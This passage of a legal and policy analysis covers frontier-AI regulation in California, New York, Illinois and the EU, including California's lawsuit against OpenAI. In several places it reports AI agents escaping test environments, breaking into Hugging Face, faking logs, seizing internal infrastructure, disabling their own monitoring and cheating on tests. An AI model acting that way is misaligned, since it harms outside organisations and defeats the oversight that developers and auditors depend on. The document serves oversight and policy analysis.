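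They also favour collecting reports from many kinds of people, who may know different things about the same event. This mattered in July, when Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack before the developer did. SB 53 already lets the public report critical safety incidents to the state, but Hugging Face could not have known on July 16 that a frontier model had deceived its developer.

Most of these drawbacks look manageable. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice for urgent incidents, with details after the company has contained them, and periodic summaries of less serious events. States could let companies combine and anonymise some of these. The law would also need minimum standards for risk assessment, because otherwise companies could avoid finding reportable incidents by not looking for them. This approach would distinguish an agent that entered someone else's computer from one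 that cheated on a coding exercise. The present definition hardly does so, since neither is clearly reportable.

### OpenAI's request to widen SB 53

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass an outside party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI also wanted stronger protections against models getting around a developer's internal controls.

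The proposal would have covered the Hugging Face breach without requiring proof of deception or catastrophic risk. The word "could" might also extend it to near misses. But the proposal is tailored rather closely to that breach and may miss other incidents. The false report to the Philadelphia police probably involved no security controls. Agents that took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, as California alleges some did, would not count as having attacked an outside party.

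Calvin, of Encode, welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to many policymakers. Business Insider's Pranav Dixit suggested, more cynically, that the request could let OpenAI advertise how powerful its unreleased models were and take credit for slowing them down. The request came in the last days of the legislative session. In September OpenAI adopted a disclosure framework and promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can revise it.

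### California v. OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. The suit relies on two areas of law much older than frontier AI. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law allows officials to ask a court to stop a danger that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Neither depends on how much compute a model used, whether the developer has released it or how many people it has hurt, so the gaps in SB 53 do not affect the suit.

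To prove deception, the state has to show that OpenAI's public statements about safety were likely to mislead people. The complaint alleges that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure test environments, but failed to follow its internal policies and for weeks missed signs that agents had escaped. This is probably the state's most straightforward argument, because a court can compare what the company said with what it did, without deciding how safe AI testing should be. The state also alleges that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission.

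The nuisance claim requires a broader judgement. According to IBTimes UK's summary, California argues that unsafe testing could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than it benefits society. OpenAI can answer that developers learn which safeguards a model needs by testing its dangerous abilities. The state does not have to dispute this if it can show that better containment would have allowed the same tests at less risk. It also has to persuade the court that the danger extends well beyond Hugging Face and continues today. The complaint cites the other incidents, and the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Bonta pointed to OpenAI's discovery, reported in October, that agents used inside the company could disable their monitoring.

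Much of the case may depend on what OpenAI could have foreseen, as it would have under SB 1047. OpenAI called the breach "unprecedented", while the state calls it "entirely foreseeable". Arnold and Llerena, who wrote before the suit, found it hard to imagine that OpenAI expected its agents to escape or to attempt such an elaborate attack. The state can reply that OpenAI only had to foresee the general danger. The company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, it knew that models cheat on tests, and it had removed the safeguards itself. This made some kind of escape foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted the target. The irregular activity in May would help the state most if the state can show that the right people at OpenAI knew about it.

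The state seeks an injunction, the return of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business arm. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2), less than half SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement, or every person who saw one, as a violation.

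The injunction is probably the greater threat to OpenAI. It could require the company to test and develop its models safely, and a judge would have to decide what that meant. California's legislature chose not to set such a standard in SB 53, so a court could end up setting one for a single company, with less technical help than an agency would have.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta support his claim that other labs share the challenge. That may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it also suggests that the danger was widely known. The stronger safeguards matter more to the injunction, which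 concerns future conduct, than to penalties for what happened in July.

No court appears to have ruled on California's claims by December 5, 2026.

### Other cases under general law

California's suit is the first by a state specifically over the cyberattacks, but other authorities had already used general consumer law against AI developers. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing the company of hiding serious risks while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight more attorneys general filed separate suits on October 14. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive practices, confirmed in October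 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic.

Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on November 12. They rely on the same Unfair Competition Law as Bonta but want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Their task is harder than Bonta's because private plaintiffs under that law must show that they lost money or property, and the Attorney General does not. They are also asking a judge to stop an industry's main activity, a much larger step than ordering one company to contain its tests.

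Lawsuits can reveal information that reporting laws leave confidential, but they can be slow. On December 3, a federal judge in California ordered the release of a mass shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, with limited redactions, in negligence suits over the killings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had wanted to keep the conversations sealed, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The ruling has no direct bearing on the Hugging Face case. It came almost ten months after the shooting, which is too long for a regulator that needs to know whether a model is still escaping from its tests.

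## New York and Illinois: a release ban removed and outside audits required

A lawsuit can expose a failure only after it has happened, so New York and Illinois looked for ways to act sooner. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which banned the release of any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and the rewritten law has no such ban. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year, an idea that California and New York had both dropped.

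### How the RAISE Act changed

The changes are clearest from three texts: the New York State Senate's copy of the bill as introduced in March 2025; AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), which contains the bill as passed that June; and the replacement, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January and Hochul signed on March 27.

| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Final, March 2026 |
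|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Critical harm: at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | The same figures | Catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Models | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, or distilled from such a model | The same, but distilled models only above $5 million | Above 10^26 operations |
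| Release despite an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Banned | No ban |
| Independent audit | Every year | None | None |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees and some contractors | None | None |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of the cost of training compute | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Injunctions | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |

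The lower casualty figure broadens the final definition, but other changes narrow it. For a model acting on its own, the June text covered much the same range of crimes as SB 1047, while the final text uses SB 53's shorter list. The final text also drops the June clause on distilled models, which would have closed one of the easier ways to stay below a compute threshold.

Hochul used a chapter amendment, a New York custom in which the governor signs a bill and the legislature then passes agreed changes. The June text was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, or March 19, 2026, counting from December 19. On a literal reading, the release ban was in force for eight days before the replacement moved the Act's start to January 1, 2027.

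### What the ban would have asked a court to decide

The ban in the June text resembled SB 1047's. Each developer would have judged its own model, and the Attorney General could have sued for a fine or an injunction. The ban would also have covered some internal use.

To enforce the ban, the state would first have had to show that a release created a risk of critical harm. If the danger came from a human attacker, the definition of critical harm also required that the developer's activities be a substantial factor in the harm, that the attacker's conduct be "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and that better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably prevent or reduce the harm. The March version had asked only whether the developer had made the harm substantially easier or more likely.

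The word "probable" could have defeated much of the ban's purpose, because a biological attack is a possible but seldom probable consequence of releasing a dangerous model. A court that read the word strictly might have found that the ban hardly applied to misuse and mainly covered models acting on their own. Under a broader reading, the court might have asked whether someone among millions of users would probably attempt an attack eventually.

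The court would then have had to decide whether the risk was unreasonable, a word the Act did not define. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* puts the ban under the heading "strict liability", which usually means liability regardless of how careful someone was. That label is too strong because, as with SB 1047's ban, whether the risk was unreasonable would have depended partly on what precautions were available.

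American courts often approach that question by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it should prevent. Suppose extra filters cost $20 million a year and halve the chance that a model enables an attack killing 10,000 people. If the chance without the filters is 1 in 1,000 a year, they save an average of five lives a year. At $10 million a life, that is worth $50 million, so releasing the model without them looks unreasonable. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the filters save an average of one life every 20 years, worth $500,000 a year, and leaving them out looks sensible. Competent experts could defend either estimate, because there is no record of such attacks to check it against.

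The state would also have needed evidence quickly. The June text required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and gave the Attorney General access to their safety protocols, but it did not require developers to submit the test results. In a case like GPT-6 Astra's, the Attorney General would have had about four weeks between the company's first warning and the release to obtain the results, find experts and persuade a judge.

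In her memorandum on the bill, Hochul objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That is a fair criticism of the phrase "unreasonable risk", but legislators could have made the ban more specific. For example, they could have forbidden developers to release a model that had crossed their own highest threshold unless they had put in place the safeguards they had promised for that level.

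Dropping the ban also removed a rule that would have been easy to apply in some cases. If a company's own tests showed that a model gave expert help with biological weapons, and the company published the weights anyway with no safeguards, a judge could call the risk unreasonable without a precise probability. Under the final Act, such a company breaks the law only if it violates its own framework, misleads the public or fails to make a required disclosure.

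### New York's oversight office

The final Act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the agency that regulates New York's banks and insurers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that this office, instead of the Attorney General, will receive developers' safety reports. Large frontier developers will split the office's running costs.

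Each of them must file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years or when the information changes. The statement names the company, its offices, its main owners and three people whom officials can contact. Operating without a current statement is illegal, as it would be without a licence, but the statement contains nothing about safety, and the Act gives the office no power to refuse one because a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

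New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. California allows 15 days. The shorter deadline would not have helped with the Hugging Face breach, because New York adopted California's definition of an incident. The June text might have helped, because its definition of a safety incident was close to SB 1047's.

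The office's power to make rules could matter more than the deadline. The office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency, such as further information after an incident. This might allow it to ask for reports of near misses without new legislation. A developer would probably object that a rule cannot extend a duty the statute limits to critical safety incidents, and a court might agree. The clause covers only information, so the office could not easily use it to restore the release ban or require audits.

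Gluck notes that California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they "approach" matters such as thresholds and safeguards, while New York's final Act requires them to describe in detail how they "handle" these matters. New York's wording may make companies say more about what they actually do, but Gluck thinks the difference may have no practical effect.

The Attorney General still brings the lawsuits, and the office must consider passing incident reports on but doesn't have to do so. The fines apply to the same violations as SB 53's. The penalty clause no longer mentions injunctions, though New York's Attorney General has an older, general power to seek them against repeated illegal acts in business. The office can learn a good deal from what companies send it, but the Act gives it no express power to inspect a company to check whether the information is true.

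### What the Illinois audit covers

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. According to Capitol News Illinois, he believed Congress should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to. The act follows the definitions and most of the duties in California's SB 53, and it adds New York's 72-hour deadline and a similar registration scheme. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the annual audit as the significant step beyond the other two states' laws.

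Before Pritzker signed the bill, the law firm Akerman explained the case for the audit, saying that neither California nor New York has a clear way to check that companies follow their safety frameworks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification.

The audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Act, which requires a company to write, publish and follow a framework, report on new models, and avoid false statements about its framework or catastrophic risk. This means the auditor must examine what the company did as well as what it published. The auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe or whether the framework is strict enough.

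The required audit does not directly cover the duty to report critical safety incidents or the protection for whistleblowers, because these are in sections 15 and 20. It may cover incident reporting indirectly, since the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents. The omission looks like a drafting oversight, because elsewhere the Act lets companies comply by following an equivalent federal law only if that law also requires audits of incident reporting.

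The auditor must show competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the audit's result. Unlike SB 1047, the Act sets no penalty for a careless auditor.

An auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company can require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The Act does not expressly mention staff interviews or direct testing of models. An auditor could argue that both are reasonably necessary, but a company might answer that conversations and running models are not "materials".

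### What happens after a bad finding

The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

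The Act is unclear about how much more officials may see. One clause gives them access on request "with redactions", while another exempts unredacted reports they hold from public records requests. The original New York bill clearly gave the Attorney General the unredacted report on request. If Illinois officials can see only the redacted version, a company could remove the details they need to judge a serious finding.

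A bad audit finding carries no automatic penalty. The company does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, stop using a model or delay the next release. The Attorney General can sue if the underlying conduct broke the framework or another duty listed in the penalty clause, but a finding that internal controls are weak may not lead to a fine. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

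The audit report could still change a company's legal position. Illinois has the same good-faith defence for false statements as California, but a developer will find that defence much harder to use once its own auditor has contradicted the statement. Investors, customers and insurers could also read the published summary.

### Approved auditors in California

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, neither of which requires a frontier developer to hire one. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. A March 2026 draft of the bill, summarised in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, also prohibited conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure, and required the state to manage reports of misconduct.

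California's SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a higher status, the independent verification organisation, for auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors apply, what criteria they must meet and when it will suspend or remove them, considering grounds such as conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. An organisation may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but it cannot accept payment that depends on the result or be controlled by that company.

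An earlier draft would have created a commission to write minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for safety, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law drops the commission and requires the agency to consult working groups on standards, but it lets each applicant propose its own benchmarks and methods. California will therefore have more control over who may call themselves an expert auditor than over what those auditors must check.

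*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents SB 813 as proof that California is taking the lead, although under the law's express terms nobody has to undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system in the state. A developer's main legal incentive to volunteer is that an audit following a recognised standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit, though it does not decide the case. A good result would help the developer in court, but a developer that expects a bad one has a reason not to request an audit, since the result could help the people suing it.

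The California and Illinois laws would work better together. Illinois requires audits but has no body to vet the auditors. California will vet auditors, though it doesn't require audits, and a developer is free to hire a California-approved organisation for its Illinois audit. The timing is a problem because California's deadline for setting its vetting criteria is the day Illinois's audit duty begins, and auditors can apply only after that.

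Newsom also issued an order in September 2026 to speed up implementation of the two laws. SB 813 allows this because its deadline is "on or before" January 1, 2028. If the agency finishes several months early, it could approve some auditors before the first Illinois audits. The order cannot make audits compulsory in California; that would require another law.

### Levels of assurance

Audits of the same company can provide very different degrees of confidence, so the January 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The first is an audit of a particular system over a limited time, and the fourth is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper treats the first level as a baseline for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

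Higher levels require more access because the auditor has to take less on trust. Suppose a company claims its monitoring catches 95% of attempts to misuse a model. An auditor with ordinary customer access can try some attacks and see how many succeed. With internal documents and staff interviews, the auditor can check how the company calculated the figure and whether anyone objected to it. To rule out deception, the auditor must also know that the documents are complete, that the model being tested is the one in use, and that the monitoring stays on after the audit. That requires lasting access to the company's systems, which thieves could exploit if the auditor's security were poor.

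A company's AI models can deceive an auditor even when its staff cooperate fully. For example, an auditor who relied on the logs that OpenAI's agents faked during the Hugging Face breach could have reached a false conclusion. A high-level audit would have to include independent records, kept where the models cannot alter them.

The Illinois audit probably belongs near the lower end of this scale. It covers the whole organisation and gives the auditor access to confidential documents, but it happens once a year, and the auditor has no sure way to find documents the company leaves out.

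### Whether outside audits would work

Critics of mandatory audits can point out that auditors have no settled standard to apply. Illinois requires "generally accepted auditing standards", but the established ones come largely from financial auditing. They cover how to gather evidence and stay independent, but not how many attacks a safe model should resist.

Illinois partly avoids this problem by having auditors judge each company against its own framework, though this gives companies another reason to promise less. Auditors can check a specific promise, such as a fixed period of outside testing, but they could reasonably disagree about a vague one. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor would have faced the same ambiguous wording as everyone else, although an earlier audit might have exposed the ambiguity before the dispute.

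The shortage of qualified auditors looks easier to manage. Illinois requires audits only for companies with more than $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the state may need no more than a dozen or so audits a year. The Act also lets an accounting firm hire specialists for the technical work. But many of those specialists have worked for frontier developers or may hope to. The Act's ban on financial interests applies to the audit firm, while the firm's staff only have to disclose their conflicts, so someone who still owns shares in a former employer could arguably help audit it.

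Payment is a more serious problem. An auditor who writes a harsh report may not get next year's contract, even if this year's fee was fixed in advance. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories reduced it. The researchers changed several things at once, and a pollution reading is much easier to recheck than a judgement about AI safeguards. Still, the experiment suggests that changing who selects and pays auditors can make them more independent.

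Neither Illinois nor California has adopted that model. Both ban fees that depend on the audit's result, which prevents the crudest form of pressure, but developers still choose their auditors. California can withdraw its approval of an auditor, which gives recognised auditors a reason not to be too lenient. That power would matter much more if Illinois required developers to choose from California's list, or if either state assigned the auditors itself.

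A company that keeps weak promises should pass an honest audit, and the public might then mistake a clean report for evidence that the model is safe. Audits are annual, but the industry releases several models a year, so a report may describe safeguards for models that customers no longer use. The audit may also not examine the newest models closely, because the Illinois framework duty has the same 10^26 threshold that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below.

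Even an audit that mostly checks paperwork has some value when the alternative is no check at all. Auditors need records, so a company that expects an audit has a reason to keep test results and logs that state laws do not otherwise require it to preserve. The low governance scores that Stelling and colleagues gave developers suggest that even routine scrutiny would be new to many of them. An auditor with a legal right to unredacted material would also be better placed than California's Attorney General, who complained about OpenAI's answers to subpoenas.

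These arguments support Illinois's requirement as a way to catch broken promises. They are weaker support for using audits to decide whether a frontier model is safe enough to release. To decide that, an auditor would need a standard that the developer had not written and enough time to apply it before the release.

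## The EU AI Act: systemic risk and a central regulator

In the European Union, a public regulator can question both whether a developer's safeguards are adequate and whether the developer has kept its own promises. The first draft of the EU AI Act regulated AI systems according to their intended purpose, such as screening job applications. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, legislators added rules for the general-purpose models behind these systems. Developers have had to follow these rules since August 2, 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce them through its AI Office since August 2, 2026.

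### How the Act defines systemic risk

The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) reprints the Act's definition, which has three parts. First, the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Second, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". Third, the risk must be able to spread at scale through the value chain, which includes companies that build products on the model.

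The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss, and the harm does not have to come from a single incident. Sending millions of voters individually tailored false messages could qualify even if nobody was injured, as could gradually damaging many users' mental health.

The first part works as a test of marginal risk. If an old, small model can write the same spam as a frontier model, the spam is not a risk specific to advanced models. But the most advanced models change as new ones are released, so on a literal reading, a danger could stop being systemic once ordinary models caught up, even though it was just as great.

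### The 10^25 presumption

The Act reduces this problem by also using a compute threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online edition of the amended text, places a model in the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A model below California's higher threshold may therefore still be covered in Europe.

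*Article 52* requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Since developers can estimate compute in advance, the notice should often arrive before training ends.

With the notice, the developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, a company that used 2 × 10^25 operations inefficiently could submit test results showing that its model is far behind the leaders. The burden of proof is on the company, and the model stays in the class if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient.

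The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It may act on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a panel of independent scientists. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class.

These powers address Governor Newsom's objection that SB 1047 would overlook smaller models. The Commission can amend the threshold and add benchmarks without new legislation, whereas California's legislature has to vote. The weak point is that the Commission may not know which models qualify. Developers must notify it of any model with high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute, but the developer of a cheap distilled model might not test it against the leading models, or might not admit that it matches them. The Commission would then have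 to discover the model itself.

### What developers must do

Article 55 of the Act gives developers of systemic-risk models four main duties, which Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists from the Commission's guidance. Developers must evaluate their models, including through adversarial tests for weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, record and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. Releasing a model under an open licence does not exempt it from these duties.

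The article does not specify how thorough any of this must be. Independent experts filled in the detail in the Code of Practice, which the EU published on July 10, 2025. The Code is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is only for developers of systemic-risk models. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still meet the Act's requirements but has to show that it does so in some other way. Signing the Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

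Signatories must always assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier to build.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
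- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

They must also look for other systemic risks. The Code suggests many areas to consider, including discrimination, democratic processes, concentration of power and the welfare of animals and other non-humans. Each company decides which of these risks its model poses.

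For each risk, the company tests the model, works out how harm could occur and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate". By the time of release, the company must give the AI Office a report that explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. The report includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each of those tests. Only national security laws can justify redactions. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report every six months.

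After release, signatories must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that are no more dangerous than one already assessed are exempt. A company cannot take legal action against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and in most cases it cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

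### Who decides which risks are acceptable

The Code allows a signatory to develop, release or use a model only if the systemic risks are acceptable. This resembles the release bans in SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act, except that each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. For the four named risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also justify the tiers and add a safety margin in case tests miss capabilities or safeguards fail.

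CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that companies define the tiers in advance, so that they cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release. The Code weakens this protection by letting companies update their frameworks, but they must record how and why they made each change and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. A company that relaxed a tier shortly before a release would therefore leave a clear record.

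Suppose a developer decides that biological risk is unacceptable only when a model can design a new pathogen without expert help. Its new model cannot do that but can coach a novice through making a known pathogen, so it passes the developer's test. The AI Office could still object that the criterion was too lax to satisfy Article 55, because the legal duty to reduce systemic risk does not depend on the company's framework. California's Attorney General has no comparable argument under SB 53. The AI Act gives no figure for how much risk is too much, so a court would have to settle the dispute without one.

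### The Commission's enforcement powers

The Commission would normally begin with a request for information under Article 91. The request must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the possible fines, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' analyses. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can then order corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which summarises a report by the German technology site Heise, the Commission can also have a model withdrawn or recalled.

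Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin quoted by TNW (The Next Web), points out that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation can lead to a fine "on its own". The Commission can therefore fine a company for withholding evidence without proving that its model is dangerous.

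The powers have limits. Mondaq mentions interviews and inspections of company premises only for certain AI systems, not for general-purpose models. Models on the market before August 2025 have a transitional period. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports that the EU postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 at the earliest in the AI Omnibus amendments.

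### The first requests

The AI Office used these powers within a month. Mondaq dates its first formal requests for information to August 29, 2026, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had reported them three days earlier. One set, about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, went to developers of some of the most advanced models, which the Commission did not name. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

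All the companies had answered the questions about safety, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. On November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their models' escapes from test environments, a step that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described to Portuguese journalists on November 9. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, which had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

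Virkkunen admitted that the Commission lacked a full picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission had received incident reports but had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing.

On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model under these rules yet.

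### Staff, access and American pressure

The AI Office is small for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. A Commission official told Soares that 38 of the office's 145 staff are in the safety team and 34 are in the compliance team. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on*, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

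If Kumar and Manning's forecast for models trained with more than 10^25 operations is right, there will be roughly three to eight such models for each of the 38 people in the safety team by the end of 2028. Not all will reach the EU market, and many will need little attention, but the team cannot test every one in depth.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and can send it formal alerts about particular models. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on developers' results.

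Until August, the Commission could get access to models only if companies volunteered it. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, the Commission still could not test Claude Mythos Preview in May after four or five meetings with Anthropic, although Britain's AI Security Institute could. In June, Anthropic agreed to share Mythos. The Commission can now demand access, but it still needs people with the expertise to use it.

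The United States also constrains EU enforcement, since most of the leading developers are American. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google in July under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened substantial tariffs. The Commission replies that its digital laws apply wherever a company is based. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) notes that the Commission fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress €550 million the same month. A fine under the AI Act could still lead to US retaliation against European carmakers or farmers, a risk that a technical regulator cannot manage.

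### Firm enforcement or dialogue first

Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use them early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She would focus on the few companies with the most capable models and start with areas such as cyber risk, without ignoring biological risks or loss of control just because there had been no visible warning. If late or incomplete reports have no consequences at first, developers will learn that they can delay.

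In November a second group of organisations, including The Future Society, urged the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check developers' claims about compute and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

The Commission official who spoke to Soares described the aim as a "constructive dialogue". Starting that way makes sense because developers know far more about their models than the AI Office does, and a company that expects a fine may tell the office less. The Commission could also lose its first court case if it relied on a doubtful reading of the Act, and the judgment might narrow the law for every later case. Google DeepMind and Anthropic prefer industry-led safety standards, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led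 EU safety rules for frontier AI*. Such standards could make the duties more precise, but the companies would be helping to write the standards used to judge them.

The argument for dialogue has weakened since 2025. Developers had a full year in which the duties applied but the Commission could not fine them, and the Commission still learned of incidents from newspapers. The most promising early use of penalties is against companies that answer late or incompletely. The Commission could bring such a case without proving what counts as an acceptable systemic risk, and doing so would protect the flow of information that dialogue depends on.

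### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the Act's definition of a serious incident was a poor fit from the start. Legislators wrote it for AI systems with a particular purpose and did not adapt it when they added the rules on models. It covers an event that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

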